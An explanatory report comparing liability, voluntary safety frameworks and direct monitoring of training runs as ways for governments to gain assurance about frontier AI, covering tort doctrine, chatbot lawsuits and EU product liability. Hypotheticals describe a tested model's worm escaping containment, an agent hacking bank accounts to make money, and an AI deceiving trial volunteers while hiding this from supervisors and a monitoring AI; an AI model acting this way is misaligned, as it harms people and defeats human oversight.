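# Liability, voluntary safety frameworks and direct monitoring of AI training runs: how much assurance each gives a government

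## What assurance is and where governments can look for it

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. These models write software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. The same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack, and a model might also do serious damage that neither its maker nor its user intended. A government that takes these risks seriously must decide, while a company is still training a model, how far to trust that the model will not cause severe harm. At that stage nobody can say exactly what the model will be able to do, and the company holds most of the information about it.

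Governments have three broad approaches to this problem. Under liability, a developer must pay for the damage it causes, either only if it failed to take reasonable care (negligence) or regardless of the care it took (strict liability). Under voluntary safety frameworks, the developer writes its own policy linking dangerous capabilities to tests, safeguards and decisions, and publishes reports on how it applies that policy. Under direct monitoring, the government or its agents use their own access to observe chips, training runs or unreleased models. Each approach can make severe harm less likely, but they differ a good deal in how well a government can tell, when it has to decide, whether they are working.

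### Assurance, compensation, punishment and transparency

Such a government wants what engineers call assurance. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a vocabulary agreed between three standards organisations, defines it as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". NIST, the US standards agency, uses almost the same words for claims about security and privacy.

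Assurance always concerns a claim, which the standard defines as a true-or-false statement about a defined property, with limits on how uncertain the statement may be, how long it holds and under what conditions. "This model is safe" does not qualify. "For the next six months, behind its present filters, this model will not give an untrained person enough help to make a dangerous pathogen, and the chance that this is wrong is below one in a thousand" has the right form, though it is far from obvious that anybody could support it. Supporting a claim takes evidence and an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. An official who is confident only because nothing has gone wrong so far has hardly any grounds for that confidence. A safety case is a document that sets out such an argument for a stated activity.

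A developer may have excellent grounds for confidence but keep them to itself, which leaves the public no better placed than before. For public purposes, assurance therefore means that someone other than the developer has justified confidence that severe harm will be prevented or stopped in time. An account of a disaster written two years later gives no assurance about that disaster, even if it is complete and accurate, because it comes too late to prevent or stop the harm.

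Other writers use the word for an activity. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes assurance as a process of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use it for constructive review at every stage of a system's development, and reserve "audit" for a narrower check on results, mostly after deployment. These activities may well produce justified confidence, but they do not guarantee it. Even a long review gives officials little more reason for confidence if the reviewer saw only what the company selected.

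Compensation differs from assurance because it comes after the injury. It moves the cost from the victim to whoever caused the injury, which is fair and useful, but money cannot undo a death. The prospect of paying compensation or being punished can prevent harm indirectly, by giving a developer a reason to take more care. An official who relies on this effect must assume that the developer's managers foresee the harm, expect a court to hold them responsible, have enough money for the threat to matter, and choose precautions that work. These assumptions may all be true, but they are not evidence about the particular model now in training.

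Transparency comes closer, since assurance needs information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that transparency alone cannot be enough for the most capable systems, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expert judgement to interpret, and outsiders have good reason to doubt companies that check their own work. Assurance is also possible with little transparency. If an inspector with full access published a single sentence, people who trust the inspector could have more justified confidence than a thousand published pages would give them.

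### Why the developer's own confidence is not enough

A developer knows more about its AI models than the government does. It chooses the training data, sees every test result (including those it does not publish), reads the logs of how its staff use the model and knows when the next training run will begin. Officials know what the company publishes, what it tells them in private and what the law requires it to hand over. Economists call this an information asymmetry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it among the main difficulties for policymakers, along with gaps in scientific understanding, and says the two together create an "evidence dilemma", in which officials can act early on thin evidence or wait for better evidence and risk that the harm comes first.

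Companies can withhold information without acting in bad faith. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) discusses firms that hire outside assessors and then withhold what the assessors need. Some worry about commercial confidentiality, some prioritise delivering the product, some are unaware of the risks their systems pose, and some fear that sharing too much would weaken their security. Full disclosure would improve a government's position but may still fall short of assurance. Officials would need people able to understand the material, and they would share the developer's own uncertainty about the model. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes, in its summary of the international report, that tests before deployment do not always predict how a model behaves in the world.

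The developer also does not bear all the harm it may cause. A harm is external when it falls on people other than those who decide whether to run the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a precaution costs $20 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point. It saves society $100 million on average, five times its cost. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss, the precaution saves the developer $10 million on average, half its cost. A company that considered only its own finances would decline the precaution, even if it meant no harm and calculated correctly. Competition can worsen the problem, because a company that pays for such precautions may fall behind one that does not.

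Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that AI development also produces benefits that the developer is not paid for. A developer made to bear every cost but able to collect only part of the benefit might do too little valuable development. So external harm is a reason for a government to intervene in the developer's decision, but it does not determine how strongly the government should intervene.

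Unequal information and external harm are a worse problem together than separately. If the developer bore all the harm, the government could mostly leave the decision to the developer, which understands it best. If the government could see everything, it could correct the developer's incentives with a suitable rule or charge. In practice, the developer has too little reason to act on what it knows, and the government has a reason to act but lacks the information to do so well.

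### The life of a model

A model begins as a large collection of numbers, called weights, with no useful pattern. During a training run, computers repeatedly feed data through the model, compare its output with a target and adjust the weights slightly. Engineers measure a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of the international report. A chip performing a million billion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that much arithmetic, while ten thousand such chips running nonstop would need just under four months.

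A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Brundage and colleagues include any model no more than a year behind the state of the art, because capability is more directly related to risk than the amount of computing is. Laws usually rely on a set amount of computing, called a compute threshold. This has the practical advantage that officials can count or estimate the computing before anyone can test the finished model's capabilities.

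In the first stage, planning, the developer decides how large the model will be, what data it will learn from and how many chips the run will use. A safety framework can already matter if the developer has committed in advance to halt the work when certain test results appear. Direct monitoring can also start at this stage, since large orders for chips and electricity leave traces outside the company. Liability affects planning only if managers expect that they could be sued. They may then set aside more money for precautions, but officials cannot see whether they did.

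Pre-training comes next and typically takes weeks or months. The model picks up broad knowledge by learning to predict text and other data. The developer can save and test copies of the model during the run, and its safety framework may commit it to doing so. A government monitor could track how many chips are in use or, with much deeper access, examine the run's records. No one has been injured yet, so a court ordinarily has nothing to decide.

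The developer then gives the model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. This is reinforcement learning, and it counts as part of the training run. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international report, says that improvements increasingly come from refinement after the initial training. A test at the end of pre-training can therefore give a poor picture of the model a few months later, whoever runs it, and a monitor who stopped at that point would miss the later changes.

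A company's staff may use a model for software and research work before its release, or without ever releasing it. Outsiders usually see least at this stage, called internal deployment. Brundage and colleagues observe that a developer might keep certain dangerous systems for internal use only, and tests of its public products would then not cover them. A safety framework helps if it covers internal use and the developer follows it. A monitor needs access to unannounced models. A model can cause severe harm even at this stage. In a hypothetical case in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, researchers ask a model under test to write a sophisticated computer worm, which escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. The company could face lawsuits over the damage even though it never released the model.

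Release normally brings the most public information, because the developer publishes test results and many outsiders begin to try the model. It also removes options, since a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded. By then, monitoring of training is useful only as a source of records about what the developer knew.

If harm occurs, victims and investigators start to produce their own information, and liability law can then be applied. Injured people can sue, and the court can order the developer to hand over internal documents that no official has seen. The plaintiffs still have to link the developer's conduct to the model's behaviour, and that behaviour to their injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that lawsuits often take several years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and that the great majority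 of viable claims settle before then.

Lawyers sort legal tools by where they fall along this sequence. Some rules, such as speed limits, apply before harm occurs, so an official can punish a breach even if nobody was hurt, as when a driver is caught speeding on an empty road. Remedies such as damages apply after harm, as when an injured pedestrian sues. The prospect of a remedy also affects behaviour beforehand, but only a rule gives an official something to check before harm occurs.

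### Four questions about each approach

How much assurance a government gets depends on what it learns, when it learns it, who has checked the information, and what the government can do next. A weakness in any one of these can undermine the rest. Even accurate information does little to prevent a harm if it arrives after the harm has happened, or if it reaches an official who has no power to act.

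A government learns from liability cases how a particular harm happened and what the developer did or failed to do, usually long after the event. Each side's lawyers and experts have strong reasons to test the other side's account, so a case that reaches judgment can produce well-examined facts. The court can then award damages, and other developers may take note, but the award does not itself stop a training run.

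A government learns from a safety framework what the developer has promised and whatever the developer chooses to report, in some cases before release. Unless outsiders have had access, only the developer has checked its work. Officials can ask questions, apply public pressure or propose a law, but a voluntary promise gives them little power to compel anything.

During a training run, direct monitoring could show a government how much computing a developer is using and, with deeper access, what the training consists of and what the model can do. The government's own staff or agents check the information, so the reliability of the findings depends on their skills and access. Monitoring can give early warning, but it can prevent harm only if somebody has legal authority to halt the run or the release and is willing to use it.

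A government can combine the approaches, and some existing arrangements fall between them. Reporting laws require developers to disclose some of what they might otherwise volunteer, with penalties for failing to report or reporting falsely. In outside audits, an independent person or body reviews a developer's claims for the people who rely on them, but the depth of review varies widely. In the scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors at the least demanding level take the company's statements largely at face value and could not discover a concealed training run. Audits at the most demanding level should expose deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs, but in January 2026 they judged this level infeasible for now. Auditing at that level is hard to distinguish from direct monitoring.

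Advocates of these approaches disagree mainly over who should hold the knowledge and the power. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one, but they would keep both, partly because courts treat a breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, in part so that society does not depend entirely on governments having the necessary expertise and speed. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to be able to monitor frontier development and halt it, internationally if need be. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that considers human extinction a likely result of the present course, an estimate few governments share. Their case for building this capacity rests only partly on that estimate, since they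 argue that it would also serve more ordinary security purposes, such as reducing the risk of terrorism. They concede that building it and then calling a halt would be difficult, and that a halt would delay AI's benefits.

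## How the threat of damages makes a developer take care

A government that relies on liability lets the developer choose its own precautions and tries to make a bad choice expensive. Economists describe the developer's decision with a formula. Let x be what the developer spends on precautions, including the income it gives up by testing for longer or releasing later. Let p(x) be the yearly probability of harm, which falls as x rises, and let D be the damages the developer expects to pay if harm occurs. Its total expected cost is x + p(x)D, and a developer interested only in money picks the x that minimizes this total. It keeps adding precautions as long as another dollar of spending lowers p(x)D by more than a dollar.

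Suppose a precaution costs $300 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. Expected harm falls from $1 billion a year to $500 million. A developer that would have to pay for the whole harm, and could afford to, takes the precaution because it saves an expected $200 million a year after costs. Now suppose that half of such harms never lead to a successful suit because the victims cannot identify or prove the cause. The precaution is still worth as much to society, but it reduces the developer's expected damages by only $250 million a year, less than it costs, so the developer does not take it. The precaution saves the developer money only if it expects to pay for more than 60% of the harm.

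Delay has a similar effect. Unless the court adds interest, a developer that discounts future payments at 5% a year values $500 million due in eleven years at about $292 million, which is less than the precaution costs.

The developer also has to estimate p itself. If its managers believe the risk is 0.4% and the precaution would halve it, they expect the precaution to save $200 million and decline it. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. The companies most eager to release models may be those that most underestimate the danger, and the threat of damages does little to correct them until something goes wrong.

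### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

In the United States, a person injured by someone else's risky activity usually has to prove negligence. The best-known test comes from Judge Learned Hand's decision in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Under his formula, a defendant is negligent if it omitted a precaution whose burden (B) was less than the probability of the loss (P) multiplied by its size (L), or B < PL. If the precaution would only have reduced the risk, B should be compared with the reduction in expected loss. The developer in the example saved $300 million by leaving $500 million of expected harm in place, so it was negligent. Juries seldom make this calculation. They hear expert witnesses, and courts give considerable weight to industry practice.

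If courts are accurate and victims always sue, the developer buys the precaution under both negligence and strict liability. But strict liability makes even a careful developer pay for harm, so the two rules can lead to different decisions about whether to train the model. With the precaution in place, there is still a 0.5% chance of disaster each year, or $500 million a year in expected harm. If the model would earn $600 million a year before these costs, a developer under negligence spends $300 million on the precaution, keeps the other $300 million and trains the model. Under strict liability, the precaution and expected damages total $800 million, so the developer doesn't train the model.

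If the model benefits only the developer, society loses an average of $200 million a year from having it, and only strict liability prevents that loss. But strict liability also stops the model when other people get more than $200 million a year in benefits they do not pay the developer for, even though society would then be better off with it.

A court could in principle find that training a model was itself careless. Courts rarely decide that question, because a plaintiff normally wins by naming a specific precaution the defendant should have taken, such as a stronger filter or another month of tests. To find the training itself careless, the court would have to weigh all the model's possible benefits against all its risks, using the evidence from one person's injury. American law comes closest to this with strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives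 in a populated area. Judges consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier development might conceivably qualify, but they note that courts are reluctant to add to the list of such activities and typically do not apply the rule to a dangerous object once it has left its maker's control.

Product liability covers companies that make or sell defective products. Lawyers often call it strict, though van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture of strict and negligence-like rules that varies from state to state. When a plaintiff claims that a product's design was defective, many states require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the injury, so much of Hand's test still applies.

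One suit against OpenAI shows how a plaintiff might supply that proof. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT coached her off her medication shortly before she died. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers rely on OpenAI's published rulebook for its models. Under that rulebook, users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice has less authority. The lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the protection Wan needed. OpenAI disputes the claims, and no court has ruled on them.

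### What a plaintiff has to prove

A plaintiff in a negligence case must show that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that the injury was foreseeable and of a kind the law compensates. Strict liability removes the need to prove breach but keeps most of the other requirements. Van der Merwe and colleagues apply these requirements to three invented cases, each of which has a different weak point.

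If a computer worm escapes during testing, the claim against the developer is fairly strong, because its own researchers asked for the worm, its containment failed and no outsider intervened. But somebody must still trace the worm to the company, and the losses may be spread so thinly over so many people and countries that few victims find it worthwhile to sue.

In another case, a user tells a released model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. The developer will call the harm unforeseeable, and the plaintiffs will reply that researchers have long warned of such behaviour. Many victims would never get to make that argument. They may not learn that an AI model was involved, let alone which one, and if they do, the developer, the user and any company that modified the model can each blame the others.

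The remaining case involves a criminal who uses a poorly protected model to build a worm that he could not otherwise have built. That last condition matters because if he could have used a rival's model instead, the developer's carelessness made no difference. Even when it did make a difference, a court may treat the crime as an intervening cause that ends the developer's responsibility. Courts now tend to do this only if the misuse was unforeseeable, which is hard for a company to claim if it has published warnings about that misuse. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for easily foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect that states could divide over AI in the same way.

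Even the claim in the worked example could fail on causation. Under negligence, the plaintiff must usually show that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm. The precaution in the example halves the risk, so the chance that it would have prevented the disaster is exactly one half. A plaintiff with only that statistic loses, so she needs evidence of how this particular failure occurred. Under strict liability, she would need to show only that the model caused the harm, which is one reason the choice between the two rules matters so much for rare events.

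OpenAI has used these defences in court. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, say ChatGPT gave him detailed suicide instructions. The company denied that ChatGPT caused his death and cited his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of it, along with his breach of its terms of service (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). Other plaintiffs are suing over a mass shooting at Florida State University, also in April 2025. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, the company argued that it does not share a psychotherapist's duty to alert the authorities to a patient's credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

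### What courts learn, and when

Plaintiffs get a developer's internal documents through a procedure called discovery, which also lets each side question witnesses under oath. Plaintiffs could ask for test results, internal messages and records of who approved a release.

In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI as Jane Doe, saying that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of a former boyfriend who was stalking her. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces part of her complaint, which alleges that in August 2025 an automated safety system flagged the man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and closed his account, and that a member of OpenAI's safety staff restored it the next day. If this is true, the company will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger. The judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs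 by 17 April, eight days after she sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

So a court can get evidence quickly once it has a case. But the order came eight months after the alleged warning and three months after the man's arrest. It concerned one user's conversations, and a judge does not normally ask what a developer's next model can do.

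Evidence produced in discovery may also never reach officials. It goes to the opposing lawyers, often under a confidentiality order, and the chat logs that OpenAI cited in the Raine case are sealed. A settlement can end the case before the evidence is tested in public. However, Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written for medical companies, says lawyers abroad increasingly use documents from American proceedings, including formerly confidential ones that became public at trial.

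Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that legal discovery might lead a developer to investigate its risks less thoroughly, or write less down, to avoid creating evidence of its own negligence. A company with a good monitoring system would then be in a weaker position in court than one that never looked for risks. Legislatures could require such investigations, count them in the developer's favour, or impose strict liability for some risks, so that a developer would gain little by staying ignorant.

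### American law in December 2026

Strict product liability applies only to products, and American courts have mostly held that software is not one unless it is part of a physical object. The leading ruling the other way is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service on which people talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that the judge treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific features of its design. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the Constitution.

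The ruling binds no other court, and the judge made it before either side had proved anything. Character.AI and Google, its partner, later settled on undisclosed terms without admitting liability, according to The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*. The case will therefore produce no jury verdict or appeal.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is also unresolved. A California court grouped it with eleven similar cases in February 2026. Five of the eight cases in the original request to group them concern deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI's filings there describe ChatGPT as a "software based service", and the strict product liability claims could fail if the judge accepts that description. On 1 December 2026, twenty months after Raine died, the families were still waiting to learn whether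 the law could hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. No jury appears to have returned a verdict against a chatbot's developer by then.

The most comparable verdict comes from a social media case, in which a California jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said that Instagram and YouTube had damaged her mental health. In June 2026 the judge refused to set the verdict aside. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains the reasoning. Section 230, a federal law, protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, but the judge held that the harm came from the platforms' design, regardless of the content they carried. Plaintiffs suing AI companies are likely to use the same distinction between design and content. Meta, which owns Instagram, expects a higher court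 to overturn the verdict.

Civil-liberties lawyers worry that extending liability to chatbots would make them less useful. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, describes the case of two people who needed liver transplants after relying on incorrect information in a mushroom guide. A federal appeals court rejected their suit against the publisher because the threat of liability could deter authors from sharing useful knowledge. FIRE argues that chatbots would stop answering many practical questions if developers had to pay whenever advice went wrong. It accepts that the argument may apply differently to an AI agent that acts in the world. A company that lets its agent break into a bank is in a very different position from a publisher.

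State governments have started to sue as well. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026, after Florida filed one in June. The suits mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. This lets the states avoid the dispute over products, and discovery could give them documents that a regulator without such powers would never see. The complaints mostly list harms to individual users, but they also mention agents that commit computer crimes.

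For severe harm, the Florida State cases may matter more than the chatbot suicide cases, because they concern a user's crime against other people. OpenAI argues there that a chatbot's developer is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A developer whose model had helped with a biological weapon could make much the same argument. On 25 November, OpenAI was still asking the court to dismiss the cases before trial (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

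### European law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product however customers receive it, including over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. The directive does not cap total damages, and Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that personal injury now expressly includes medically recognised psychological harm.

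The directive also helps claimants with the two hardest parts of a claim against a developer, getting the evidence and proving the cause. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a judge can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the judge can presume the product was defective, and the company must then prove otherwise.

The directive covers severe harm unevenly. Only individuals can claim, so a cyberattack that closed thousands of businesses might cost tens of billions of euros and lead to few valid claims. Lost money does not count either, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out about AI agents that handle customers' finances. Deaths from an engineered pathogen would count, but every claimant would have to connect the death to a defect in a particular model. The directive also keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific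 knowledge of the time, though countries can limit it. A developer surprised by its own model would surely raise this defence. A model that escaped during testing might fall outside the directive if a court decided that the company had not put it into service.

A directive generally binds private companies only through the national laws that implement it, and some countries did not have theirs ready. By late October, Germany had taken significant steps, while Spain was still at an early stage. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's note of 4 December, says the Irish government expected to meet the deadline but had not yet published a draft law. Models released before 9 December stay under the old rules, which date from 1985.

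The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped claimants prove fault and causation in negligence suits, including some that product liability does not cover. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Recent incidents with AI agents have revived the subject, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes the debate over who should be liable for harm during testing, before a product exists. In October 2026 the centrist parties in the European Parliament were divided over bringing such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

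Since 30 September, people harmed by an AI system in Italy have been able to demand evidence, benefit from a presumption of causation and sue the company's insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. In Britain, the Law Commission, an official law-reform body, has proposed treating software as a product, but it does not expect to publish its final report until late 2027.

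### Centrepiece or gap-filler

Van der Merwe and colleagues would use liability mainly to fill the gaps that regulation leaves. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, replying to them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), would build the whole system around it. He starts from the harm that developers cause to others, and compares AI with climate change. A government can tax carbon because it knows roughly how much damage each ton does, although nobody can trace a flood to one factory. Weil expects that officials will be unable to price an AI developer's risk in advance, but that victims will often be able to trace a harm to a particular system. He therefore thinks the law should charge the developer after the harm occurs.

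Weil claims that such a charge adjusts to the risk. A regulator writing a rule must estimate its cost and how much safety it will add, and will sometimes be badly wrong. Under strict liability, the developer makes those estimates with better information. A jury then judges the risk after a specific system has failed in a specific way, when everyone knows more. Weil adds that courts can apply strict liability more easily than negligence, because they don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

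The worked example supports this claim only when the developer expects to pay for most of the harm. The developer responds to the risk of losing in court, which may be quite different from the risk of harm. When someone dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot, there is a record of the conversation and a family with a strong reason to sue, but there may be neither when a password is stolen. A developer that followed its financial incentives would take more care over the harms that people can trace to it, which are not necessarily the worst ones.

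Weil's argument about research is stronger. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe, so the most valuable precautions may not have been invented yet. A developer that already meets the negligence standard gains nothing in court by inventing one. Under strict liability, the developer in the example still expects to pay $500 million a year in damages after buying the precaution. A $100 million research project with an even chance of halving those damages would save $125 million on average in its first year alone.

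Other companies could copy an inventor's result, so even strict liability would reward the inventor for only part of its value. Weil accepts this and would add prizes and public funding. The incentive he describes also depends on a law that neither the United States nor Europe quite has. The European defence for undiscoverable defects excuses a developer from paying for the kind of fault that new research might have found.

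Van der Merwe and colleagues give good reasons to keep liability alongside regulation. Courts can consider new practices case by case while an agency is still revising its rules, and an industry finds it harder to capture many courts than one regulator. Where officials cannot easily detect a breach, the prospect of damages gives developers another reason to comply. But a court needs a standard of care, and where no regulation exists it will look to industry practice and expert witnesses. Van der Merwe and colleagues concede that many leading experts have close ties to the developers. Courts may therefore judge developers by standards that the developers largely set themselves.

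There is some evidence that lawsuits change developers' behaviour before any verdict. Thubron reports that after the Raines sued, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, though it relaxed other mental-health restrictions a month later. Public criticism may have mattered as much as the threat of damages. The change also followed a death and came amid a series of lawsuits over similar injuries, whereas a developer gets no such series of warnings about a harm that happens only once.

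The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Both want legislatures to clarify liability before the important cases arrive, because expecting to pay damages is what changes a company's decisions. Weil also accepts that courts cannot deal with some harms. If one developer publishes its model's weights, a foreign rival learns from them, and a third company then cuts its safety tests to stay ahead, no judge would hold the first developer liable for the accident that follows. He says governments may need to regulate the release of weights directly to address such harms.

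## Harms too large for a developer to pay

Suppose the developer in the worked example has $40 billion in assets. Its model still has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $300 million precaution would still halve that chance. But a court cannot collect more than the developer has, so under strict liability the developer expects to pay 1% of $40 billion, or $400 million a year. The precaution would reduce that to $200 million. The developer would spend $300 million to save $200 million, so it would decline a precaution worth $500 million a year to society.

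Economists call such a developer judgment-proof. Once the harm exceeds its assets, a larger harm adds nothing to the deterrent. This developer loses $40 billion whether the disaster costs $50 billion or $5 trillion. It also gains nothing from a measure that would shrink the disaster from $100 billion to $50 billion, such as a faster way to shut the model down, because it would be bankrupt either way. The $300 million precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had more than $60 billion in assets.

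The shortfall also affects whether the developer trains the model. If the model earns $600 million a year before these costs, a developer that could pay in full would not train it under strict liability, with or without the precaution. A developer with only $40 billion to lose would train it, skip the precaution and expect to keep $200 million a year. Other people would bear an expected $600 million a year in uncompensated harm.

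Negligence works somewhat better in this case, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. The developer would buy the precaution for $300 million rather than face $400 million in expected damages, assuming plaintiffs could prove that omitting it caused the disaster. A developer with less than $30 billion would skip the precaution even under negligence.

Whether developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, asks who could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, which he takes to be about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it easily, but many startups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have to raise the money from investors just after a disaster. His figures date from mid-2025, and both companies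 have grown several times over since. But a high valuation does not guarantee that a startup could pay victims, because much of its value lies in its algorithms, reputation and staff, who can leave.

No company could pay for the largest harms. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and an engineered virus could be worse.

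Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, nevertheless doubts that judgment-proofness is the industry's main problem. He thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He puts more weight on the race for market share, on founders' overconfidence, and on safety research that costs one company money and benefits them all. He may be right about a $20 billion loss, but that is little evidence of how managers would respond to a loss fifty times as large. If another $20 billion at stake would not change their decisions, the threat of a lawsuit influences them less than the formula assumes, which weakens the case for relying on damages.

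### Shavell's four conditions

The economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984), named four factors for deciding which risks to leave to the courts: who knows more about the risk, whether the people creating it could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and how much liability and regulation each cost to run.

One reason to use liability for frontier AI is that the developer knows its model best. But its advantage over officials is smaller than that of a chemical manufacturer with decades of accident records, and officials can narrow the gap by obtaining their own access.

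A developer can't pay for the most severe harms, such as a pandemic, which is a reason to prefer regulation for them. It can pay for lesser harms, such as a wrongful death, so ability to pay is no objection to liability for those harms.

A developer may also escape being sued, which further reduces what it expects to pay, and the chance of this varies with the harm. If the $40 billion developer also has an even chance that nobody will trace the disaster to its model, its expected payments halve again, and the precaution saves it only $100 million a year. A pathogen made with help from one of several similar models could easily be that hard to trace.

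Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because courts act only after somebody is hurt, while a regulator needs staff every year, even if nothing goes wrong. This saving matters when millions of motorists create the risk, but it matters less for frontier models, which only a handful of companies build. An agency costing $100 million a year would more than pay for itself just by getting the developer in the example to take its one precaution.

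Shavell concluded that liability is suited to typical accidents, and that society should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. Frontier AI poses both kinds of risk. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell's companion paper, found that using both is generally better than using either alone, because the regulator lacks knowledge and the threat of a lawsuit is too weak. Lawyers and economists have since proposed several ways to strengthen that threat.

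### Punitive damages for near misses

Nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, so Weil proposes that courts award them beforehand. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more, the court would award punitive damages for the catastrophe the system might have caused.

In his example, a company has an AI system run a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system has trouble recruiting volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining. It hides this from its human supervisors and from a second AI system meant to monitor it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive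 damages on top of the $100,000.

Existing American doctrine makes such large punitive damages hard to win. Plaintiffs must normally prove malice or recklessness, which they could seldom do against an AI developer. Courts also hesitate to award a high multiple of the compensation because of the constitutional guarantee of due process, and the multiple here is 200. Weil replies that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice, and that some precedents do allow high multiples. His argument from the purpose of punitive damages is good, since they are meant to deter conduct that compensation alone would not deter. But a state legislature can't remove a constitutional limit, and a developer facing a $2 billion award would surely appeal on that ground.

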